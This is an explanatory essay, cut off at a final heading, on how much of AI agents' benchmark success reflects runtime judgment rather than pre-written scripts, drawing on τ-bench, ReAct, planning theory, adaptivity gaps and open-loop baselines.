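# How Much of AI Agents' Benchmark Success Requires Judgment During the Task

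## What separates deciding during a task from following a script?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It observes an environment, such as a web page or a database, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until it stops. Researchers score agents on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks. Some of these tasks could also be completed by a script written before its author had seen the task's environment. An agent that completes such a task has shown very little about its decisions along the way, even though people usually read a high score as evidence that the agent can decide what to do as it goes. Counting these tasks requires definitions of "script" and "decision", and both words are harder to define than they seem.

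### What an agent benchmark contains

An ordinary AI test compares a model's answer with a label. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that agentic benchmarks instead score the outcome of many steps, which a program checks after the agent has taken them. These benchmarks consist of an instruction, an environment, tools for acting on that environment, and a grader.

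*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has one language model play a customer and another play a service agent for an airline or an online shop. The airline half has 50 tasks, a database of 500 users and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools, and a policy document with the airline's rules. The agent's prompt includes the rules, but the agent can reach the database only through the tools and never sees the instructions describing the simulated customer's request. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the expected final state. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for a required string, such as a price.

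τ-bench's database comparison doesn't score the steps an agent takes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without getting the customer's explicit yes, which breaks the policy, and still get full marks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the comparison among τ-bench's strengths because it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. That is an advantage, but because the comparison ignores the agent's steps, a pass doesn't show whether the agent decided anything.

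### The loop, and what closes it

The usual agent loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct* (short for reasoning and acting). At step $t$ the model receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ based on its context, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct added the "thought", text that the model writes to itself between actions, which is added to the context but doesn't change the environment. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the action, fetches the next observation and assembles the next context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that the model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in the next context.

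Control engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it burns for an hour whatever the temperature of the house, while one on a thermostat is closed-loop because it responds to that temperature. An agent under open-loop control chooses its whole list of actions from its goal $g$ and first observation $o_1$, so that $(a_1, \dots, a_n) = f(g, o_1)$, and doesn't change the list in response to later observations. Under closed-loop control, each action $a_t$ depends on the history up to $t$. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in this second way, as a policy that maps the whole history to a probability distribution over the next action.

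A policy that *may* depend on the history need not make much use of it, though, as the original ReAct results illustrate. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the same model scored 27.4% with ReAct and access to Wikipedia, and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory and looked nothing up. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later examined the ALFWorld setting and traced the performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. These results come from old models and prompting methods, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but it is still possible for a system to run in a closed loop and get its score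 from something else.

The thermostat makes a further point. It closes a loop, and nobody would say that it exercises judgment.

### Five ways to handle a refund

We can place systems on a five-level scale, from those that decide nothing to those that decide everything as they go. "Runtime" here means the period after the first observation of the task's environment.

| Rung | What runs | What the environment can still change | What a model decides at runtime |
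|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | An empty answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed action sequence | A list of actions, in order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Static program | Code with loops and branches | Which branch runs, and with what values | Nothing |
| Program with model calls | The same kind of code, plus questions to a model | Which branch runs, and with what values | What a piece of content means |
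| Replanning | The agent loop | The actions themselves | What to do next |

Suppose a customer asks the airline in τ-bench to cancel a flight and refund the ticket. The cancellation tool does not check whether the request meets the airline's policy. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business tickets qualify, but economy tickets qualify only with travel insurance and a health or weather reason. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human.

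When a customer whose plans have changed asks to cancel an uninsured economy ticket bought last month, the agent should refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, but so does returning an empty answer, so the empty answer also passes. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that only returned empty answers, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench paper. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where most requests call for a change. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, also has many tasks where refusing is correct, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing it.

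A script for an airline refund request might look up the reservation, cancel it, and tell the customer that the money will arrive in five to seven business days. The script's writer chose every step in advance, assuming that the ticket would be refundable. No later step depends on the result of the look-up, so if the ticket isn't refundable, the cancellation still goes through and the airline pays out money it doesn't owe.

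That last part depends on the tool. The shop's exchange tool in τ-bench checks its preconditions and returns an error if the order hasn't been delivered. If the airline's cancellation tool likewise enforced the refund rules, the same three-step list would leave the database in the correct state for both kinds of ticket, because the decision would still happen inside the tool, which would reject the bad request. So whether a list of actions can finish a task depends partly on the interface, which a benchmark's designers can change without changing the customer's request.

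With the tool as it is, the rules have to go into the script, which makes it a static program:

```
look up the reservation
if the customer has flown any segment:       transfer to a human
elif the booking is under 24 hours old:      cancel and refund
elif the airline cancelled the flight:       cancel and refund
elif the cabin is business:                  cancel and refund
elif insured, and reason is health/weather:  cancel and refund
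else:                                        refuse
```

This script handles both refundable and non-refundable tickets. It is closed-loop because it responds to what it finds, but it uses no judgment at runtime. A programmer decided in advance what to do with an uninsured economy ticket, and the reservation record only determines which line of the script runs.

The line about reasons works only if `reason` is one of a few known values, as it would be if the customer picked from a menu. In τ-bench, the customer writes sentences. "My father went into hospital last night and I can't leave him" is a health reason of some sort, but it is not about the passenger's health, and the policy text doesn't specify whose health counts. So the program uses a model to sort the message into health, weather, airline cancellation or other, then continues through the same code as before. *Web Agents Should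 Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole proposal on programs of this type. The sorting model has no tools and can return only a value of a type the program declares in advance, so what it reads can fill in a blank or determine which branch runs, but cannot add an action. If the model misjudges the hospital message, the customer gets the wrong one of two outcomes already in the code.

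At the top of the ladder, the agent has no fixed list of actions to choose from. For example, the customer with the uninsured economy ticket might ask, after the refusal, whether anything else can be done. An agent that rereads the policy might notice, in different sections, that any reservation can change cabin if the customer pays the difference and that business tickets can always be cancelled. The customer could then upgrade to business, cancel, and get the money back. The written policy appears to allow this, though a grader that expects an unchanged reservation would fail the agent. The program above doesn't include this route, so the agent would have to work it out during the task. The τ-bench paper gives a less extreme example, in which the agent has to refuse a change to a basic economy flight and offers to cancel and rebook instead.

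### Reading the situation and changing the plan

The upper two rungs involve different kinds of runtime judgment. In a program with model calls, the model interprets content, deciding for example whether a reason is health-related, whether a review is negative, or which search result the user meant. In replanning, it chooses actions that no program written in advance contained. Success at interpreting content is weak evidence of success at replanning, because a model could sort hospital messages perfectly and still fail to work out what to do when the cancellation tool goes down.

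In a clear example from Piet and colleagues, an agent must read a user's email and complete every action item in it. This task needs replanning because the emails determine the steps, so nobody can write the program first. Most cases are less clear-cut, and the boundary between deciding and following a script is unclear in at least two places.

The distinction depends partly on how many options each model call has. A program could run a loop that repeatedly asks a model to "classify" the situation into one of the airline's thirteen tools and fill in the arguments. This is technically a program with model calls, since all its possible steps are in the code, but in substance it is ReAct. Piet and colleagues forbid programs that can call sub-agents and execute whatever they return, because this recovers the full agent loop. A sensible reading is that the program has to fix the order in which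 steps can occur as well as the set of steps. There is still a continuum between a yes-or-no question and a thirteen-way choice at every turn, and a study that reports "model calls only" should say where on it the calls fall.

The other is how detailed the plan is. Even with a fixed sequence such as "Find the reservation, cancel it, confirm", much of the deciding happens at runtime if the model has to work out on the live page which buttons carry out "cancel it". Research on web agents uses "plan" for both things. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) separates static plans, which the model makes once, from dynamic plans, which it revises either when a step runs into trouble or after every step. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe an agent that writes out its complete list of actions before it starts. If the page then differs from what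 the agent expected, the run fails or the agent has to plan again. An agent that can plan again may sit on different rungs in different runs, because it replans only when its plan fails.

### Judgment that happens earlier

Writing a script also takes judgment. Somebody had to read the airline's policy, see that the 24-hour rule overrides the cabin rules, and put the branches in a workable order, which can be harder than anything an agent does at runtime. A language model can do this work too. In the design that Piet and colleagues propose, the model works as an agent while writing the program, searching the documentation, drafting, testing against simulated responses and revising. It stops before the program processes any real content from the website. A task that a script could do may therefore still require intelligence, so we need to establish when the judgment happened and who supplied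 it.

The airline tasks clearly depend on the policy in the agent's prompt. When Yao and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, well below the score for doing nothing. But the policy is available before the first observation, so someone writing a script could have turned its rules into branches in advance. Only the facts about the particular customer and ticket are unavailable until the task is under way.

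The judgment may also come from someone other than the model or the script's author. Whoever wrote the tool may have built in the checks, and whoever wrote the harness may have added retries, verification steps or a rule for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

How much the script's author knew matters just as much. An author with only the customer's request must allow for every kind of ticket. With the interface documentation, the author can write those branches, and with a few similar tasks, the author can tell which ones matter. An author who has seen the answer needs no branches. Each τ-bench task always starts from the same database, so the passing script is empty for the task with the non-refundable ticket and a single cancellation for the task with the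 refundable one. A claim that some percentage of a benchmark is scriptable means little unless it specifies the kind of script and what its author knew.

### Workflows and agents

Some of this vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which divided systems built on language models into "workflows", in which models and tools follow code paths a developer set in advance, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The definitions caught on partly because people had agreed so little on what the terms meant. Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, praised the post for defining its terms and complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition.

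Workflows correspond roughly to programs with model calls, and agents to replanning. One of Anthropic's examples of a workflow is a router that sorts customer messages, such as refund requests, into separate downstream processes. But the workflows in the same post also include a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand, which counts as replanning on the ladder above.

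A bigger difference is that the two words describe systems, while the question about a benchmark score is what its tasks required. A full agent given the refund request may look up the ticket, deliberate at length and correctly refuse, even though an empty answer would also have passed. The agent's architecture shows how it approached the task, but we can learn what the task required only by trying it with a simpler system.

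## How can one calculate the share of success that needs runtime judgment?

The simpler system can be a script. Someone writes one for each task in a benchmark, runs them all and counts the passes. If 50 of 100 scripts pass, half the benchmark is scriptable under the conditions set for the scripts. These include the kind of script, what its author knew, how long it could be and how often it had to work. Setting them carelessly can raise the share to 100% on any benchmark whose tasks have solutions.

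### The scriptable share of tasks

Let $C$ be the kind of script (a rung of the ladder, such as fixed action sequences or static programs), $I$ the author's information, $L$ a limit on the script's length, and $q$ a required success rate. Benchmarks reset a task's environment before each attempt, sometimes to the same starting state and sometimes to a different one. A task is scriptable if a writer who has only $I$ can produce a script of kind $C$, no longer than $L$, that passes on at least a fraction $q$ of resets. For a benchmark of $N$ tasks, the scriptable share of tasks is

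$$s(C, I, L, q) = \frac{\text{number of tasks scriptable under } C, I, L, q}{N}$$

The refund request already showed why the kind of script matters. The other conditions are less obvious.

The scriptable share depends on what the script's author knows. Benchmark designers usually write a reference solution for each task, which is itself a script, partly to prove that the task can be done. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, has 84 core tasks. All 13 models failed six of them in all 16 attempts, yet the reference solution to each of the six passes. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran the same check on 481 software repair tasks. The reference patch passed all 481 and an empty patch passed none. Designers tend to discard tasks that fail this check, so a script copied from the answer completes nearly every remaining task.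 A scriptable share measured that way would only show that the benchmark has few broken tasks.

The fairest choice is probably to give the script's author only what the agent has before its first observation, which is normally the request, any policy document and the tool descriptions. An author who has also seen similar tasks knows more than the agent did, so the result measures how repetitive the benchmark is instead.

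A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block also justifies the length limit. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. Two people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list every string in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine looks up the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one, and types the next sentence from it. It would answer anything sensibly, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking. He extended the argument to robots. If an eye or a microphone has finite resolution, it can deliver only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, and the team could list those too.

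Philosophers still disagree about what Block's machine proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute doesn't affect the calculation, because the machine makes no judgment at runtime on either view. The same construction works for any agent benchmark, since a table that lists the correct action for every possible history of observations is a static program. If scripts can be any length, every task that an agent could solve is scriptable, and the share of success that needs runtime judgment is zero.

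Such a table would be impractically large, with about $10^{15}$ rows for ten possible observations at each of fifteen steps. A language model run without randomness is a more practical loophole, because it is also a fixed function from context to action and its weights existed before the task began. Without a limit on length, someone could paste the model into the "static program" and call the result a script.

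The choice of limit is arbitrary, so a careful study might report the share at several limits. A program's length depends heavily on the interface. Piet and colleagues point out that if one call returns the complete list of matching products, the program's length grows with the logic of the task, not with the number of pages it might encounter. If the program can only click, it needs far more branches for the same task.

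Requiring a high success rate over repeated resets rules out lucky guesses. Suppose 70% of refund requests concern refundable tickets. The three-step list that always cancels then passes on 70% of resets, so it counts as a solution at $q = 0.5$ but not at $q = 0.95$. This check doesn't work on a benchmark like τ-bench, where each task always starts from the same database. There the list passes either every time or never, so a lucky guess can't be distinguished from a rule that works.

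A robotics study, *Encore* (2026), shows how to run the check. For each of 90 task variants, an agent using the model Opus 5 wrote a control program and revised it on 15 starting states. The agent then froze one version, which ran once on each of 50 states the agent had never seen. The evaluation rejected any program that tried to read the signal marking the end of an episode, so each program had to check its own results. With 50 unseen states, a perfect score puts a program's true success rate at 94% or higher with 95% confidence, whereas a perfect score on 15 would support only 82% or higher.

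### Plans that work blind and plans that branch

Researchers in automated planning distinguished these kinds of script long before language models. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) separates conformant planning from contingency planning, now usually called "contingent planning". Conformant planning looks for a plan that uses no sensing and succeeds whichever permitted state the world is in. In contingent planning, the plan branches on what sensing reveals. For example, if nobody can tell whether a surgical instrument is sterile, the conformant plan is to sterilise it anyway.

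*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions $\pi = (a_0, \dots, a_n)$ that can run in order from every possible initial state, with the goal true at the end. Such a plan is a fixed action sequence with $q = 1$. Even checking a proposed plan is computationally hard, because the number of possible initial states can be exponential in the number of unknown facts. Palacios and Geffner also remark that few practical problems are purely conformant.

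Smith and Weld's main example is an old puzzle called the bomb in the toilet. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms it. Dunking both packages works without knowing which one has the bomb. But if dunking a package permanently clogs the toilet, so that it can't take another, no blind plan works. A plan that could first detect the bomb would need only two branches, one for each package. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* makes the general point that some problems have conditional solutions but no conformant ones.

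A contingent plan is a tree. The system performs the action at the root, makes an observation, and follows the matching branch to the next action. A static program is a compact way of writing such a tree. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) notes that complete trees can be prohibitively large for practical problems, and so uses planning during execution instead. According to *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), planners of this sort assume values for whatever they don't know, plan as if these were correct, act until an observation contradicts one of them, and then plan again.

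Making new plans at runtime doesn't necessarily put a program at the top of the ladder, because ordinary code can do it without any model making decisions. A classical planner, for example, searches over a list of actions and their effects supplied in advance, so it belongs with the static programs. Because such planners are powerful, a "scriptable" task isn't necessarily easy, and a study that allows planners inside its scripts should report that.

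The lunar paper also lists the assumptions of contingent planning: an accurate description of the possible starting states, actions that always have their stated effect, instant sensing, and no dead ends. On the Moon, records become inaccurate, grasps fail, readings take time and a damaged connector stays damaged. Many benchmarks come closer to meeting these assumptions. A simulated airline database starts exactly as described and its tools do the same thing every time, though a wrongly cancelled ticket is still a dead end if the grader compares the final database with the expected one. A script's pass rate in such an environment may overstate how well it would do outside it.

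*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that guess at what they haven't observed and commit to a long plan with planners that plan only over what they have observed. The two approaches reached similar accuracy across three models, but the second made fewer failed attempts and more model calls. A grader that checked only the final result would have scored them about the same, despite these differences along the way.

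### How much looking is worth

A pass or a fail is a crude measure of how much a plan loses by not looking. Optimisation theory has a finer one. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, define the adaptivity gap of a class of problems as

$$\sup_{x} \frac{\text{ADAPT}(x)}{\text{NONADAPT}(x)}$$

where $x$ ranges over all instances of the problem, $\text{ADAPT}$ is the expected value of the best policy that can react to what it observes, and $\text{NONADAPT}$ is the expected value of the best plan fixed in advance. On any single instance, the ratio measures how much reacting can help there. It is never below 1, because a policy that can react is free not to.

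For example, suppose the task is to delete an invoice that is equally likely to be in any of eight folders. Trying to delete it from the wrong folder does nothing. An index lists the right folder. Reading the index takes one step, and so does each deletion attempt. The share of success that needs runtime judgment then depends on how many steps the benchmark allows.

| Step limit | Best fixed sequence | Read the index, then delete | Ratio |
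|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 4 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

With eight steps, the fixed sequence can try every folder, so looking gives no advantage, much as in the example of dunking both packages. But if deleting from the wrong folder destroys something the user wanted, a fixed sequence can try only one folder. It then succeeds one time in eight whatever the step limit, and the ratio is 8. With $n$ folders the ratio would be $n$, so problems of this type have no finite adaptivity gap.

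In the stochastic knapsack problem that Dean and colleagues studied, the gap does have an upper limit. Each item has a known value and a random size that becomes known only once the item is packed. Packing stops at the first item that doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. One of their examples has three items worth 1 each and a knapsack of capacity 1. Item 1 is equally likely to have size 0.2 or 0.6, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 is equally likely to have size 0.4 or 0.9.

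A fixed order of 1, 2, 3 always packs item 1 and packs item 2 only when item 1 turns out small, so its expected value is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$. No fixed order does better. An adaptive policy also starts with item 1. If item 1's size is 0.2, item 2 fits exactly. If it is 0.6, the policy tries item 3 instead, which fits half the time. The expected value is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1.75$, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed value is 7/6.

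Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4, so some fixed order always gets at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy gets, regardless of the number of items or their size distributions. The adaptive policy can be much more complicated than the fixed order. In another of their examples, with $n$ items of two types, the optimal decision tree has at least $\binom{n}{n/2}$ leaves, which is 184,756 for 20 items.

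The exact gap is still unknown. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound from 1.25 to about 1.37. The paper mainly studies a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything packed so far, and puts the gap for that version between 2 and 8.47. This version is closer to an agent task graded pass or fail, where one bad step can undo several good ones.

They also studied how much a limited number of looks at the contents of the sack helps. In the harsher version, a single look can multiply the expected value by up to $1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$ compared with never looking. If every item is large, a modest number of looks achieves almost as much as full adaptivity, because only a few items fit in the sack. Agents may be similar. A task could require observation at one or two points and be routine everywhere else, so an agent that consults its model at all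 thirty steps would be making only one or two decisions that matter. This is a guess by analogy, and the knapsack bounds don't carry over to websites or code repositories. Dean and colleagues note that the adaptivity gap isn't meaningful for problems where a solution must react to new information just to be valid.

The adaptivity gap also measures the value of observation, which differs from the value of judgment. In the invoice problem, a two-line static program can read the index and get the full benefit of observation. The task would require runtime judgment only if the index contained a note such as "filed with the Lisbon trip", which the program would need a model to interpret. To isolate judgment, one has to compare an agent with a static program, since a fixed sequence does worse than both.

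### The scriptable share of successes

The count so far leaves out which tasks the agent solved. Half of a benchmark could be scriptable while the agent's successes fall mostly in the other half, and its score would then be good evidence of runtime judgment. The relevant measure for an agent is the scriptable share of its successes, which is the fraction of the tasks it solved that a script of the stated kind also completes.

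Suppose that, of 100 tasks, the agent solves 70, the scripts solve 50, and both solve 45.

| | Script passes | Script fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Agent fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The scriptable share of successes is 45/70, or 64%. The other 36% are tasks where the agent did something that the scripts couldn't. The agent solved 25 of the 50 tasks that the scripts failed, or 50%, compared with 70% of all tasks. The 64% describes where the agent's score came from, and the 50% is a better guide to how it would do on a benchmark made up entirely of tasks that the scripts can't complete. A script also completes five tasks that the agent doesn't, so the agent is not simply a script with extra abilities.

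Counting the overlap first with static programs, then with programs that can also call a model, separates the need to interpret content from the need to replan. Suppose the scripts that solve 45 of the agent's 70 successful tasks are static programs, and adding model calls to read and classify content raises the overlap to 58. Then 45 of the agent's successes (64%) need no runtime judgment, another 13 (19%) need a model to interpret content within a fixed program, and the remaining 12 (17%) may need replanning.

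### When only totals are published

Papers often give one score for the agent and one for the baseline, without a list of which tasks each solved. Let $a$ be the agent's score, $s$ the script's score, and $b$ the fraction of tasks both solve. The overlap can't exceed the smaller score. It also can't be so small that the two sets of solved tasks add up to more than the whole benchmark. So

$$\max(0,\ a + s - 1) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(a, s)$$

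With $a = 0.7$ and $s = 0.5$, the overlap $b$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The scriptable share of the agent's successes, $b/a$, is therefore between 29% and 71%, and the agent's score on the tasks that scripts can't do, $(a-b)/(1-s)$, is between 40% and 100%. The same two totals could come from an agent that replans very well or from one that mostly follows routines.

Total scores sometimes don't narrow down the share of an agent's successes that a script could match. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 35% and the empty answer scored 38%. These add up to less than 100%, so the two might have no successes in common, but the empty answer might also have passed every task that GPT-4o solved. The range is narrower at high scores. If an agent scores 95% and a script scores 50%, they must share between 45 and 50 successes in every 100 tasks, so the scriptable share of the agent's successes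 is between 47% and 53%. As an agent's score approaches 100%, this share approaches the scriptable share of all tasks, so the script's score alone is nearly enough to estimate it.

Independence between script and agent success is a poor assumption, though it would give a single answer (50% in the example) by setting $b = a \times s$. Short tasks with clear instructions are probably easier for both, which would raise the overlap above that product.

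The better remedy is to publish results for each task. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on comparing coding agents more cheaply, notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public trials per task. With such records, anyone who writes a set of scripts can calculate the overlap without running the agent again.

### Floors and ceilings

A working script proves that its task can be scripted, at least as the benchmark grades it. A failed script is only weak evidence that the task can't be, because the writer may have missed a branch, misread the documentation or given up after an hour. Counting the tasks that real scripts complete therefore gives a minimum for the scriptable share. That count will also rise over time, since models now write the scripts and are getting better at it, so any reported share should include the date and who or what wrote the scripts.

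The airline tasks that can be passed with an empty answer are scriptable under the benchmark's grading, even though a real airline's customers would complain about blank replies.

Expert annotation errs in the opposite direction. For each task in the web benchmark WebArena, Piet and colleagues judged whether someone could write a program in advance from only the user's request and the interface specification, assuming the website had a complete, typed and trusted interface. They concluded that 81% of the tasks needed no model calls at runtime. The annotators didn't have to write or run the programs, so they could overlook a missing field or an ambiguous request that would break real code. One annotator labelled each website's tasks, then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed. This is a reasonable way to settle hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often two people working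 separately would have disagreed.

The assumption about interfaces probably matters more, and it is why Piet and colleagues call their result an upper bound. They judged all 129 tasks on WebArena's discussion forum to be programmable, but the forum's programming interface supports only 33% of them. Unlike a measured share, which reflects what someone managed on the existing website, an annotated share describes what the tasks would require on a well-equipped one.

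The share of success that needs runtime judgment is $1 - b/a$, so these errors in $b$ shift it in the opposite direction. Scripts that fail because too little effort went into them make $b$ too small, so the 36% in the example is an upper bound. Replacing the scripts with optimistic annotations would make $b$ too large and give a rough lower bound. The gap between the two results would show how uncertain the estimate is, but few studies have used both methods on the same tasks with the same agent.

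### Agents that solve a task only sometimes

The two-by-two table treats each task as solved or unsolved, but an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, from three models in two harnesses. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Scores still varied when the models' sampling temperature was set to zero.

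The variation between runs comes from particular tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Nguyen ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. It solved 10 in every run, 83 in none, and 35 in only some.

For Nguyen's agent, the number of successes is therefore 10, 45 or 25, depending on whether a success means solving the task every time, solving it at least once, or the average per run. Imagine a set of scripts that completes exactly the 10 reliable tasks. The scriptable share of the agent's successes would be 100%, 22% or 40%. The average is the most sensible default, because it matches the score that benchmarks normally report. If $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the script completes that task and 0 otherwise, then

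$$\text{scriptable share of successes} = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times. A task that the agent solves half the time then counts as half a success. They also suggest reporting the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds and the chance that all of them do. Calculating the scriptable share under each measure would help show whether routine tasks are the ones that agents solve reliably. If they are, the share should be higher when a task counts only if all $k$ runs succeed.

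Unsolved tasks need the most care, because repeated failure doesn't prove that the agent can't solve a task. Nguyen notes that an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of failing it eight times in a row. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Two modified versions of the agent, run in the same sessions as the original, solved 7 of the 83 "never solved" tasks, with 10 successes in 664 runs. Nguyen did not credit the modifications, because the original agent might have done the same with more attempts. Likewise, the five tasks in the example that a script completes and the agent doesn't may include some that the agent would solve with more runs.

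Repeating runs on the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks. If the 70 tasks the agent solved are a sample of all the tasks of that kind it could solve, then finding that 45 of them are scriptable is compatible with a true scriptable share of about 53% to 75%, even if the scripts are perfect and the agent's results never vary.

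## How well do agents score when they ignore what they see?

Writing a script for every task in a benchmark takes a lot of work. An easier check is to run every task with a single system that ignores its observations. Any task it completes can be done without observation, at least as the benchmark grades it, so the system's score is a minimum for the share of tasks a script could complete. Researchers in video games, robotics, language and navigation ran such checks before language-model agents were common, and some of the scores were surprisingly high.

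### Memorised games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games on which researchers test systems that learn by trial and error. The original console had no source of random numbers, so a game always starts in the same state, and the same joystick moves always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this. The Brute does not interpret the screen. It keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally makes a random move to search for a higher score.

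In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen and was famous for matching humans on many Atari games. The Brute won on two of the five games they compared.

They also introduced "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the player's new move and repeats the previous one. If $a$ is the chosen move and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, the game carries out

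$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

If each move has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one ($\varsigma = 0.25$), a memorised sequence of 20 moves, each different from the one before, has a 0.3% chance of being played exactly as planned. A player who watches the screen can correct for a repeated move at the next step.

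| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply and DQN's barely changed. Other researchers had tried milder remedies, such as making the player wait a random number of steps at the start or beginning from a position in a human's game. Machado and colleagues found these inadequate because the game is still deterministic once play begins, so methods like the Brute still do well. They built sticky actions into a new version of the platform and published results for 60 games under the new rules for later papers to compare against.

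The Brute had 50 million frames of practice on exactly the game it would play, so it was like a script whose author knew the answer. Scores on a game that never varies can't distinguish a player who looks from one who has memorised the moves, so the Brute's scores don't show that Space Invaders can be played well without looking. The same problem applies to τ-bench, because its tasks don't vary either.

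### Robots that walk without sensing

In robotics, an open-loop controller did well for a different reason. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made five simulated robots move by having each joint follow a wave. The target position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

where $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while a leg swings and another while it stands. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot senses, so a computer can work out every target before the robot takes a step. An optimiser chose the constants, about a dozen of them, by trying values and keeping those that scored well.

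These waves performed about as well as PPO, a standard learning algorithm whose networks had about 800 times as many parameters. They scored higher than two other learning methods and lower than a third, SAC. When the researchers made a sensor fail, the learned controllers got worse but the waves were unaffected. Random pushes did hurt the waves, because the controller could not detect them. On a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04. The waves' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that robot.

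It would be odd to call this cheating, since the tasks reward moving forward and a repetitive program can produce the repetitive motion needed on flat ground. There is also some feedback at a lower level, because the standard controller that turns each target position into a motor torque works by comparing the target with the joint's actual position. Similarly, the shop tool in τ-bench checks an order's status before an exchange. In both cases, the plan can ignore feedback partly because a lower-level component uses it.

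Raffin and colleagues proposed the waves as a baseline for other researchers to report, and did not suggest that they should replace learning.

### Answering from half of the input

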